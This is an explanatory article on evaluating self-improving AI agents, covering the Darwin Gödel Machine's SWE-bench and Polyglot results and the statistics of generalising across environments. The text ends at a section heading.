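# Why results from one or two benchmarks do not show that a self-improving agent has become better in general

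## Self-improving agents and how they are tested

A self-improving agent is an AI system that uses its own work to change parts of itself and keeps some of those changes for later tasks. To find out whether the changes helped, researchers usually run the original and changed versions on a benchmark, which is a set of automatically scored tasks, and compare the scores. Most published evidence of improvement comes from only a few benchmarks, and often the same benchmarks were used to guide the changes.

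### Agents and the parts that can change

An agent here is a foundation model together with a scaffold. The foundation model is a large neural network, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-4, that takes in text and returns text or code. The scaffold, which some papers call the harness, is everything around the model that lets it act on a task. In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the agent at time $t$ as a pair $(\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and $\Sigma_t$ is the scaffold, which they split into prompts, memory, tools and control logic.

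A change of scaffold can make an agent much better at a set of tasks even when its model stays the same. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of programming tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one, CodeR.

An agent can improve itself by changing its model's weights or its scaffold. Retraining the weights is slow and expensive, and it affects everything the model does. Changes to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to undo. For example, the agent might rewrite its standing instructions, store a lesson from a failed attempt, write itself a better file viewer, or change its control code to try each task three times. On Ren and colleagues' definition, the change has to last, so an agent that takes notes during a task and loses them at the end has adapted to that task but has not improved itself. Gao, Geng and colleagues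 (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, add that the change must come from the agent's own experience and that the system must have some means of exploring or learning on its own initiative. They treat full autonomy as an aspiration and include systems in which people still do part of the work.

### The improvement loop

Most of these systems run some version of the same cycle. The current agent attempts a batch of tasks, and the system records what the agent did and how it scored. An improver, which may be the agent itself or a separate model, uses those records to propose a change. The system applies the change to produce a candidate agent and scores the candidate on tasks. It then uses a rule to decide whether to keep the candidate, and the cycle starts again from one of the agents it has kept.

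The scores come from an environment, a setting with its own observations, actions, rules and scoring. Gao and colleagues define it as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts without seeing the full state of its world. They define a task as an environment plus a goal. For example, an environment might give the agent a copy of a software project and a written bug report, let it run commands and edit files, and score a success if the edited project passes certain tests.

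A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks in the environment just described. Several benchmarks can share one kind of environment. The SWE-bench website lists the original set of 2,294 tasks, the Verified subset, and a Lite subset of 300 that is cheaper to run, and all of these tasks are repairs to Python projects. A task family is a narrower group of tasks that need similar skills and share a scoring method, such as bug repairs in the web framework Django. A domain is a broad kind of work, such as coding or web browsing, and can contain many environments.

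The gain is the score of the changed agent minus the score of the starting agent under the same conditions. If $\bar{U}(\Pi, B)$ is the average score of agent $\Pi$ over the tasks of benchmark $B$, then

$$\text{gain}_B = \bar{U}(\Pi_n, B) - \bar{U}(\Pi_0, B),$$

where $\Pi_0$ is the starting agent and $\Pi_n$ the agent after $n$ rounds of the loop. An agent that goes from 20% to 50% has a gain of 30 percentage points. The subscript $B$ is easy to drop in conversation, but a gain is always a gain on some particular set of tasks.

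### Two coding benchmarks

The example that follows uses scores from SWE-bench and Polyglot. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected real bug reports and feature requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, together with the fixes that the projects' developers accepted. The agent receives the text of the report, which averages 195 words, and the whole codebase, which averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, and must edit the code in response. The developers' own edits averaged 33 lines in one or two files, so much of the work is finding the right place to edit.

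An edit counts only if it passes all of a set of tests that the agent never sees. Some of these tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they check that the problem is gone. Others passed all along and check that the edit has broken nothing else. In one task, a user reports that a function in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the hidden test runs the function on that expression and checks the answer. In 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. OpenAI later had 93 software developers screen a large sample of the tasks for vague reports and unfair tests, and 500 tasks from that screening became SWE-bench Verified.

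Polyglot comes from Aider (2024), the project behind an open-source programming assistant of the same name. Its exercises, such as "poker" and "bowling", are taken from Exercism, a website where programmers practice. Aider had seven models attempt all 697 Exercism exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, and kept the 225 that no more than three of the models solved. Tests again decide whether a solution is correct.

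Polyglot covers six programming languages, while SWE-bench covers only Python. A SWE-bench task may require edits to several files deep inside a large project, whereas in Polyglot the agent mostly writes a solution from scratch in a single file. SWE-bench is also so widely used that its tasks are probably in the training data of current models, which is less likely for Polyglot. But both are sets of programming problems in which the agent gets a code repository and an instruction, changes the code, and passes or fails based on automatic tests.

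### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known system of this kind is probably the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 and that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. In practice, nobody can supply such proofs for a complex system. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with an experiment, in which it changes its code and runs the new version on a benchmark.

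A run begins with an archive that holds one deliberately simple coding agent. The agent's scaffold has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The weights of the agent's model stay frozen throughout the run, so any improvement comes from changes to the scaffold.

Each iteration starts with the choice of a parent from the archive. The choice is random, but it favours agents with high scores and few children. Agent $i$ has the weight

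$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its benchmark score as a fraction and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. The probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. To see how this works, take an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and already has four working children. Its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An agent that solves only 20% but has no children has a weight of about 0.047, so the procedure still picks it roughly half as often as the much stronger agent.

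Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses the parent's failure on a benchmark task. It receives the parent's code, the log of the failed task and the task's hidden tests. It is instructed to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, not one specific to a single project, and to write it as a GitHub issue. The parent then works on this issue as a programming task, changing its own code to produce a child.

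The system then scores the child in stages, because full evaluations are expensive (60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350). On SWE-bench, every child is first tested on ten tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. Those that pass get 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140, bringing the total to 200. The first ten tasks all come from Django, and the next 50 are half Django and half Sphinx, a documentation generator. The last stage adds Astropy, a library for astronomers, so the whole search uses only three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Polyglot has two stages, with ten exercises and then 50.

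A child agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even when it scores worse than its parent. Zhang and colleagues wanted to preserve weak agents that might lead to better ones. The ancestry of their best SWE-bench agent includes two agents, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored below their parents, though later descendants surpassed the parents' scores. Each run had 80 iterations and produced one new agent per iteration. The agents could rewrite their own code but had no access to the researchers' fixed rules for choosing parents and managing the archive. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

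### What the runs produced

The score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The score on Polyglot rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 exercises used in the search. Because 50 is a small number, Zhang and colleagues then ran the starting agent and the best agent on all 225 exercises. The starting agent solved 32 (14.2%) and the best agent solved 69 (30.7%). The headline gains are therefore 30.0 points on SWE-bench and 16.5 points on Polyglot. Each benchmark had its own run, so these gains belong to two different agents, and each final agent's headline score is on the benchmark that guided its development.

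The changes are fairly ordinary. The file tool can now show selected lines and replace a single passage instead of a whole file. The best SWE-bench agent also checks its edit before submitting it, and tries again if the edit is empty or touches only test files. Other changes made the agent produce several solutions and used a model to choose among them.

The full system beat two control versions, which helps show where its gains came from. In one, the starting agent made all the modifications throughout the run, even after better agents were available. This version reached 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on the Polyglot subset. The other had no archive and always continued from the latest agent that still worked. It reached 23.0% and 14.0%. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the full Polyglot run three times and got a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the result on that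 benchmark does not appear to be due to one lucky search.

These scores are out of date as measures of what AI can do, since they come from models of 2024 and early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench and o3-mini on Polyglot. Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark*, a third-party tracker, lists GPT-5 at 88.0% on Polyglot. That figure is not directly comparable with the Darwin Gödel Machine's, whose agents had one attempt. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* explains that models on the public leaderboard get two attempts and receive their test results after the first. SWE-bench Verified is also dated, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed". The experiment remains a good example because Zhang and colleagues documented it in unusual detail, including the names of the tasks.

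They also state two key assumptions, that an agent with a higher benchmark score is a better programmer in general, and that a better programmer is also better at modifying itself. For the second, they argue that an agent changing its own code is doing a coding task, so whatever makes it a better programmer should also make it better at improving itself. If both assumptions hold, a rising benchmark score tracks the agent's ability to modify itself, which drives the self-improvement loop.

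The developers' own descriptions differ in tone on how far the improvement extends beyond the benchmarks. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an article for a general audience, calls the improvements "fundamental and broadly transferable", and the developers did test the final agents with other models and on tasks outside the search. The ethics statement in Zhang and colleagues' paper is more reserved and describes benchmark gains as "necessary but insufficient indicators of general AI development". Someone who wants to use such an agent to search the web, analyse data or run a long correspondence has two scores to go on, one from repairs to Python projects and one from programming exercises, and neither measures performance on that work.

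## What it means to say that an agent has improved in general

A gain is specific to a set of tasks, so a claim that an agent has improved in general is a claim about many gains. Let $g(e)$ be the gain in environment $e$, averaged over all the tasks that $e$ can produce. Nobody can observe $g(e)$ directly, but a benchmark built on $e$ estimates it.

### Three readings of "better in general"

Take a collection of environments and give each one a weight $p(e)$, with the weights adding up to 1. An agent could then be "better in general" in any of these senses:

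- Its average gain is positive, so that $\sum_e p(e)\,g(e) > 0$.
- Its gain is positive in more than half of the environments.
- It loses nowhere and gains somewhere, so that $g(e) \geq 0$ for every $e$ and $g(e) > 0$ for at least one.

These senses come apart easily. In the invented table below, three agents have changed themselves, and the numbers are their gains in percentage points.

| Environment | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
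|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | +30 | +3 | +5 |
| Programming exercises | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Web shopping | −3 | +4 | 0 |
| Data analysis | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Customer service | −4 | −20 | 0 |
| Average, equal weights | +4 | −2 | +1 |
| Environments with a gain | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Agent A is better only on average, and agent B is better only in most environments. Agent C improved in only one of the five environments but got worse in none, so it is also better on average.

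Agent A's average also depends on how much weight each environment gets. If bug repair makes up 5% of someone's work and the other four environments share the rest equally, the average change is 0.05 × 30 − 0.95 × 2.5, or about −0.9 points. Agent A is better on average only for people for whom bug repair is more than about 8% of their work.

Which sense matters depends on what the agent is for. A company that runs an agent on a known mix of work cares about the average, weighted by how much of each kind of work it has. Someone choosing an agent for one job of an untested kind may care more about the share of environments with a gain. A company that already relies on the old agent will worry about losses, because agent B would ruin its customer service.

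Real results can split in the same way. *RecurSciBench* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested four self-improving systems on scientific modelling, where an agent gets a dataset and has to predict unseen measurements. Each system improved itself on one group of tasks. Xu and colleagues then froze it and ran it on 20 other tasks, five each from physics, chemistry, the life sciences, and earth and space science. They did this with six groups of source tasks for each system, which gave 24 improved agents.

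One of the systems, EvoScientist, changes itself by storing memories and reusable skills. After it had worked through the chemistry tasks, its scores on the 20 test tasks rose by an average of 2.24%. It gained in three of the four sciences and lost 1.26% in the life sciences, but it improved on only 8 of the 20 tasks and got worse on the other 12. Much of the average gain comes from a 7.28% gain in physics, which Xu and colleagues trace to two tasks.

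Whether a small change counts as a gain or a loss can depend on the averaging method. The same agent's mean score in chemistry fell from 0.5008 to 0.5001, while its mean percentage change was +0.21%. Percentage changes give extra weight to tasks on which the starting agent did badly.

Of the 24 improved agents, half had a negative average gain and none gained in all four sciences. All 24 did worse on at least 8 of the 20 tasks. Some of those losses are surely noise, since Xu and colleagues had at most three runs per task. Noise is a problem for any standard that requires no losses. If an agent's true gain is exactly zero in each of 20 environments, about ten of the measured gains will still be negative. A workable standard would allow losses up to a margin fixed in advance.

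### Which environments the claim covers

All three senses presuppose a collection of environments, or, in statistical terms, a population. If a claim of general improvement does not specify a population, nobody can test it, because no result could count against it. If the new agent is worse at booking flights, a defender of the claim can reply that "general" never included booking flights. If the agent is better, the same defender can count this as support.

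A population can be a list, such as twelve named websites, or a rule, such as "bug reports in open-source Python projects that have automated tests". A rule lets other people pick a new environment and check the claim against it. A claim about average improvement also has to state how much weight each environment gets.

The usual formal statement of what a self-improving agent is for has the same dependence on a chosen set of tasks. Gao and colleagues write the objective as

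$$\max_f \sum_{j=0}^{n} U(\Pi_j, \mathcal{T}_j),$$

where $f$ is the method that turns each agent $\Pi_j$ into the next, and $U(\Pi_j, \mathcal{T}_j)$ is the agent's score on task $\mathcal{T}_j$. The sum runs over a given sequence of tasks. A system can do as well as possible by this measure while its performance on every other task remains an open question.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, argues that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and that any attempt to reduce it to a single linear scale is arbitrary. If that is right, there is no neutral way to choose a population of environments and weight them, so someone has to choose. The weights would hardly matter if a single underlying ability drove performance everywhere, a view the paper rejects, because any broad sample of environments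 would then measure that ability about equally well. Having to choose need not be a serious obstacle, since a hospital and a software company can choose differently and each can publish its choice.

On the same account, one failure at a seemingly obvious task does not show that an agent lacks general ability, because the paper predicts that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at such tasks. A loss in a single environment refutes the claim that there are no losses, but not the claims about the average and the majority.

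### A ladder of claims

Populations also differ in how far they extend beyond the tasks that guided the changes. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) points out that the kind of transfer a test examines depends on how the test tasks relate to the training tasks. For an agent that improved itself on the 50 Polyglot exercises in the Darwin Gödel Machine's search, the claims would be as follows, from narrowest to broadest.

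| The agent is better at... | Tasks that would test this |
|---|---|
| the tasks used | the same 50 exercises |
| new tasks from the same environment | the other 175 Polyglot exercises |
| new environments in the same domain | SWE-bench's repairs to large Python projects |
| new domains | shopping on a website, or reviewing research papers |

The Polyglot run provides some evidence on all of these except new domains. On the 50 exercises used in the search, the score rose by 24 percentage points. If the starting and final agents each matched their earlier scores on those 50 when they later attempted all 225, then the starting agent solved 25 of the other 175 exercises and the final agent solved 50, a gain of about 14 points. Zhang and colleagues also ran the final agent on SWE-bench, where it scored 24.5%, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

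The gain need not shrink like this at every step. In the other direction, the agent that improved itself on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent that improved itself on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues take these cross-benchmark results as evidence of "general skill acquisition". The results support a claim about new environments, but both environments belong to the domain of coding.

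Cross-domain generality means that an agent improves in domains that did not guide the changes made to it. Like "better in general", the term is incomplete until someone specifies the population of domains and whether the agent must improve on average, in most domains, or in every domain.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) formally define a closely related idea in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They train language models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. They call a test in-domain if it splits the tasks within each environment into non-overlapping sets for training and evaluation. A cross-domain test uses different environments for training and evaluation, so that $\mathcal{I}^{\text{train}} \cap \mathcal{I}^{\text{eval}} = \emptyset$, where $\mathcal{I}^{\text{train}}$ lists the training environments and $\mathcal{I}^{\text{eval}}$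 the evaluation environments.

Liu and colleagues evidently intend this condition to be stricter than its literal wording, which is easy to meet because two shopping websites could count as two environments. They call a move from Amazon to eBay in-domain generalisation, and they reserve "cross-domain" for tasks with substantially different tools, states or goals, such as a move from shopping to mathematics. They add that much of the published evidence for generalisation in reinforcement learning is in-domain.

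Researchers define domains differently, so the label on a result is a poor guide to its breadth. Xu and colleagues call a move from chemistry to physics "cross-domain", but in all of their test tasks the agent has to build a predictive model from a dataset. On the ladder above, these tasks look more like new environments within one domain.

Evidence that an agent has improved in a narrow sense does not show that it has improved in a broader one, or vice versa. In Liu and colleagues' preliminary experiments, scores in the training environment rose during training while scores in unseen environments fell. EvoScientist's chemistry lessons helped in physics but did almost nothing for new chemistry tasks. Training also does not always generalise best to the environments that look most similar. SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, looks much more like ALFWorld, a simulated household, than like Sokoban,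 a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. But Liu and colleagues found that training on Sokoban generalised better to SciWorld than training on ALFWorld did.

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a scale of generalisation in 2019. The lowest level is for systems that face no novelty, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible position. The next level is local generalisation, the ability to handle new examples from a known distribution within a well-defined set of tasks. The third is broad generalisation, the ability to handle a wide category of related tasks and environments, including situations the system's creators could not foresee. A car that could drive itself anywhere would have this ability. The highest level is extreme generalisation, the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

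The two scales roughly correspond. New tasks from the same environment require local generalisation, and new environments in the same domain require something closer to broad generalisation. New domains come closer to requiring extreme generalisation, but they don't fully require it if the researchers pick a few familiar domains from a list.

The ladder differs from Chollet's levels mainly in that it describes where a system has improved, rather than what it can do. An agent with a modern foundation model can write code, shop online and summarise legal documents before it changes itself. If it then rewrites its file editor, it may improve only at coding, even though its abilities are still broad. A strong result in a new domain is therefore not enough to show improvement there, and the starting agent has to attempt the same tasks for comparison.

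Chollet also asks whether a situation is new to the developers as well as to the system. This matters for self-improving agents because people choose the starting scaffold, the improver's instructions and the number of rounds. If they made those choices with a particular benchmark in mind, the benchmark is less new than it looks, even if the agent has never seen it.

### A general method or a general agent

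"It works in many environments" can describe a method that produces a good agent each time someone runs it from scratch in a new environment. It can also describe a single agent that does better in many environments without further changes.

Let $g(s, e)$ be the gain in environment $e$ of the agent that improved itself in environment $s$. The method is general if $g(e, e)$ tends to be positive, so that running it in an environment helps there. A particular agent is general if $g(s, e)$ tends to be positive when $s$ stays fixed and $e$ varies. Xu and colleagues measured every combination for their four sciences. These are EvoScientist's average percentage changes:

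| Improved on tasks from | Physics | Life sciences | Earth and space | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | +4.30 | −2.22 | −1.65 | +1.13 |
| Life sciences | +2.20 | −2.19 | +3.89 | +1.85 |
| Earth and space | +6.43 | −1.52 | +1.47 | −3.37 |
| Chemistry | +7.28 | −1.26 | +2.73 | +0.21 |

Each row shows one agent's results, so any claim about that agent should be based on its whole row. A claim about the method should be based on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which has one entry from each of the four agents. The diagonal entries average about +0.9 and the other twelve about +1.3, so for this system it made little difference whether the lessons came from the science being tested.

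The results differ more between fields than between versions. Every version gained in physics and lost in the life sciences. Part of this pattern may be an artefact, because all four versions share one starting agent. If the starting agent scored low by chance on the physics tasks, every entry in the physics column is too high.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's two headline scores come from separate runs, each scored on the benchmark used in that run and with a different model during evaluation. They show that the method worked in two coding environments when its developers ran it afresh in each. Evidence about whether a single agent improved on both benchmarks has to come from the tests of each final agent on the other benchmark.

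Someone who downloads an improved agent gets what one row of the table describes, with no further improvement. The method might produce a gain in a new environment, but the user would first have to build a set of automatically scored tasks there and pay for a run. A general method could be very valuable even if each agent it produced were narrow, though it would be a different product from a general agent.

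### A better agent or a better improver

A self-improving agent might also get better in the sense that its improver becomes better at proposing changes. This is what people usually mean by recursive self-improvement, since a better improver could find still better changes, including changes to itself.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, separate claims about the final system from claims about the process that produced it. Claims about the process might be that the gains build up from round to round, that a second run would also succeed, or that the improver has got better. A system whose improver never changes can still produce excellent agents.

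A rising score does not show that the improver has got better, because the agent it works on changes too. In an example from Chen and colleagues, two agents both score zero, but one is easy to improve and the other is hard. Any improver will add 0.8 to the easy agent's score and 0.1 to the hard agent's. If an early improver happens to work on the hard agent and a later one works on the easy agent, the later improver looks better by 0.7, even though the two are equally good. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which is about robots, similarly notes that a successor may score higher because of accumulated experience or a stronger starting system, without a better mechanism of improvement.

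A swap test can show whether an improver has become better. Researchers give an earlier and a later improver the same starting agent and the same budget, then compare the agents that result. In one test that Chen and colleagues describe, the system MetaRSI gained 7.2 points with its updated improver and 4.9 with the original. In another, on the system AIDE², the two sides finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and its developers called the result inconclusive. Such tests are rare. Of the 26 papers in Chen and colleagues' sample that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some relevant comparison, but only 4 used identical starting points and equal budgets.

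In the Darwin Gödel Machine's control run, the starting agent made all the changes. The full system scored higher, which suggests that letting the improver change was useful over the whole run. But the two runs soon had different agents to work on, so the comparison is not a swap test and does not isolate the quality of the later improver.

In that system the improver and the agent are largely the same program, and its developers assumed that better programming would mean better self-modification. Some of the same researchers have since argued in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) that this assumption is unlikely to hold outside coding, because getting better at writing poetry does not necessarily make an agent better at editing its own code. Their new system is a single editable program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both agents.

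They ran it on paper review and on designing reward functions for robots, then used the resulting programs to produce agents for a new domain, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The programs remained effective at this. Chen and colleagues did not count the experiment as a swap test, because it moved the task agent along with the meta agent. The November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* reports a further test that separates the two, and it attributes nearly all the benefit to the meta agent.

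If that result holds up, it is evidence that an improver can become better in a way that carries over to a new domain. This is separate from whether any one task agent does better across domains. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that their tests used finite benchmarks and models with frozen weights, and that the results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

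## Why many tasks in one environment are not many environments

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks and Polyglot has 225. That is a lot of evidence about whether an agent got better at repairing Python projects or at programming exercises, but it is closer to two observations about a wider population of environments. When an environment's tools, rules or scoring happen to suit the changed agent, the agent gains on many tasks at once, and more tasks from the same environment only measure that one gain more precisely.

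### A model of the measured gain

Suppose that researchers run the starting agent and the changed agent on $n$ tasks in each of $k$ environments. A simple model of the gain on task $j$ in environment $i$ is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average gain over the population of environments, all weighted equally. The environment effect $u_i$ is the true gain in environment $i$ minus $\mu$, and its variance across the population is the between-environment variance $\tau^2$. The task noise $\varepsilon_{ij}$, which has variance $\sigma^2$, includes everything specific to a single task or attempt.

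The natural estimate of $\mu$ is the mean of all the measured gains. It contains $k$ environment effects, whose average has variance $\tau^2/k$, and $kn$ pieces of task noise, whose average has variance $\sigma^2/(kn)$. If the environments are random draws from the population and all these quantities are independent, the standard error of the mean gain is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{kn}}.$$

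The number of tasks per environment, $n$, appears only under $\sigma^2$. As $n$ grows, the standard error falls towards $\tau/\sqrt{k}$ and stops there.

On a pass-or-fail task, the gain is −100, 0 or +100 points, so $\sigma$ is large. It is about 50 points for the Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot. The table uses 10 points for $\tau$, which is purely an assumption.

| Environments | Tasks in each | Total tasks | Standard error (points) |
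|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 2.6 |

With these values, 500 tasks spread over ten environments give a much better estimate of $\mu$ than 50,000 tasks in one. (They may also cost more, since someone has to set up each new environment and connect the agent to it, whereas an extra task in an existing environment is often cheap.)

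If $\tau$ were zero, any 500 tasks would give a standard error of 2.2 points, however they were spread across environments. But a test in a single environment gives no information about $\tau$. A gain of 30 points on one benchmark could mean that $\mu$ is 30 and the environment is typical, or that $\mu$ is 5 and the environment is unusually favourable by 25. The variation among the tasks gives an estimate of $\sigma^2$, but it fits both explanations equally well. With $k = 1$, any estimate of $\tau^2$ must come from outside the test.

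This is easy to miss because a single benchmark still gives a margin of error that looks reasonable. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain of 16.5 points on the 225 Polyglot exercises has a 95% margin of between about 5 and 8.5 points, depending on how much overlap there is between the exercises the two agents solved. That margin reasonably covers how the gain might vary with other exercises of the same kind, but it doesn't include $\tau$. Repeating the whole search, as Zhang and colleagues did on Polyglot, helps show how much the result depends on luck in the search, but it can't be used to estimate $\tau$ because every repeat takes place in the same environment.

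What counts as an environment in this calculation depends on the claim. If the claim is that an agent has become better at repairing Python projects in general, each project is one environment, because its tasks share a codebase, a testing setup and a group of developers. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 200 SWE-bench tasks come from three projects, so $k$ is 3 for this claim.

### The calculation for two environments

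With two environments, we can estimate how much gains vary between environments, but only from a single difference. The Darwin Gödel Machine's headline gains were 30.0 points on SWE-bench and 16.5 on Polyglot, a difference of 13.5 points.

Their mean is 23.25 points. For two values, the estimated standard error of the mean is half the difference between them, or 6.75 points. It already covers both kinds of variation, since the gap between the two measured gains reflects the environments as well as task noise. A 95% confidence interval extends from the mean by this standard error times a multiplier from Student's $t$ distribution, which allows for the fact that the variance is itself an estimate. With two values there is one degree of freedom, and the multiplier is 12.706:

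$$23.25 \pm 12.706 \times 6.75 = 23.25 \pm 85.8.$$

The interval runs from −62.5 to 109.0 points. Taken at face value, it means that two large gains are compatible with an average loss of 62 points across environments.

This calculation illustrates how little can be learned about spread from two values. It is not an estimate of the Darwin Gödel Machine's average gain. The method assumes that gains follow a normal distribution across environments, and it ignores the limits on how far a score can move. For example, an agent that starts at 20% cannot lose more than 20 points or gain more than 80. The method also assumes that the two benchmarks are a random sample of environments and that both figures describe the same agent, but the benchmarks were not drawn at random and the figures describe different agents.

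The published results let us drop the assumption of a single agent, because Zhang and colleagues also tested each final agent on the other benchmark. The agent that improved itself on SWE-bench gained 30.0 points there and 14.7 on Polyglot, which gives an interval from about −75 to 120. The agent that improved itself on Polyglot gained 16.5 points there and 4.5 on SWE-bench, which gives an interval from about −66 to 87. So combining the two agents is not why the original interval was so wide.

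Most of the width comes from the multiplier. If other evidence showed that $\tau$ was 10 points, and task noise were small enough to ignore, the interval around 23.25 would be about 9 to 37 points, which is a useful result. But $\tau$ can't be known from the two gains alone. If they had been 23.0 and 23.5, the same method would have produced an interval of only 20 to 26 points, and two values can easily be that close by luck.

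The uncertainty falls quickly as environments are added. If the mean gain and the standard deviation of 9.5 points stayed the same, the margin on either side of the mean would fall from 86 points with two environments to 24 with three, 12 with five and 7 with ten. The third environment would reduce the margin by more than the next seven combined. A developer who already has results on two benchmarks would probably learn more from testing on a third of a different kind than from adding any number of tasks to the first two.

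### What unbroken success supports

A different calculation avoids the normal distribution by ignoring the size of the gains and counting only how often they occur. If an agent shows a gain in every environment tested, we can use this calculation to work out how many of the untested environments could still show none.

Let $q$ be the share of environments in the population where the agent gains. If researchers draw $k$ environments at random, the chance that all of them show a gain is $q^k$. By the usual convention, they can rule out any value of $q$ that would make the observed result less than 5% likely, so the lowest value they can't rule out is $q = 0.05^{1/k}$. The share of environments with no gain could therefore be as high as

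$$1 - 0.05^{1/k}.$$

| Environments tested, all with a gain | Share that could still show no gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

These are upper limits, and the true share may be far lower. The calculation also favors the agent by treating every measured gain as real, when noise in the tasks will sometimes make a small loss look like a gain.

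The table gives a minimum number of environments for some readings of "better in general". To support the claim that an agent gains in more than half of a population, researchers need at least five successes out of five, because after four out of four the agent could still fail to gain in 53% of the population. The claim that it loses nowhere is much harder to support by sampling. Even after 59 successes in a row, the agent could still lose in one environment out of 20, and lowering that limit to one in 100 takes 299 successes. If the list of environments is short, researchers can test all of them and don't need to infer anything from a sample.

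If nine out of ten tested environments show a gain, the share of all environments without a gain could be as high as 39%, compared with 26% if all ten show one. Leaving out one unfavourable benchmark therefore makes a result look considerably more general than it is.

### Clark's words and Yarkoni's generalisations

Psychologists had this argument about words long before it came up for AI agents. Suppose a psychologist times 50 people on 20 nouns and 20 verbs to find out whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs. Psychologists commonly analysed such experiments by testing whether the difference would hold for new people and the same 40 words. But if several of the 20 nouns are unusually short or familiar, everyone will recognise them quickly, and testing 5,000 people instead of 50 will only make the difference look more certain.

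Herbert Clark made this criticism in 1973, prompted by Coleman's 1964 work, as Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) recount. He called the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A factor is a fixed effect if the conclusion covers only the items in the experiment, and a random effect if those items stand in for a larger population. Psychologists treated people as a random effect and words as a fixed one, but then drew conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. Baayen and colleagues add that there are too many possible words and sentences to list, so the materials in an experiment have to be a sample. Environments also have to be treated as a sample when a claim extends beyond a short list of them. If a claim is limited to SWE-bench and Polyglot, both can be treated as fixed, and $\tau$ drops out of the calculation.

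Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to measure how much the choice of analysis matters. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation among people only, or among words only, gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, which is at least half the time for a test with an intended rate of 5%.

The same thing can happen with agents. Suppose that $\sigma$ is 50 points and $\tau$ is 10, as in the table of standard errors, and that $\mu$ is zero, so the changed agent is no better on average. Researchers who test it in one randomly chosen environment and allow only for task noise will find a statistically significant change 38% of the time with 100 tasks, 67% of the time with 500, and 92% of the time with 10,000. About half of these changes will be gains. Most will be real changes in that environment, but it is a mistake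 to treat them as findings about environments in general. Adding tasks makes this mistake more likely, because ever smaller peculiarities of the one environment become statistically significant.

Forster and Dickinson, however, found that the tests that treat words as a sample were very conservative when words varied little, so they would often miss a real difference. If gains hardly vary from one environment to another, treating two benchmarks as a random sample of two will also throw away good evidence.

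In *The generalizability crisis*, Tal Yarkoni extended the criticism beyond words. He argues that psychologists routinely treat the people in a study as a sample, but few do the same for the stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly intend to generalise over them. Their verbal conclusions and statistical tests are therefore about different things. A paper might report a significant difference on one task in one laboratory and then describe it as a fact about human memory. The statistics are correct, but they don't support the broader conclusion. The same problem arises with self-improving agents. It may be correct that an agent solved significantly more of the 225 exercises, but concluding that it has become more capable requires a variance estimate that the test did not provide.

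### Baxter's conditions for learning from several tasks

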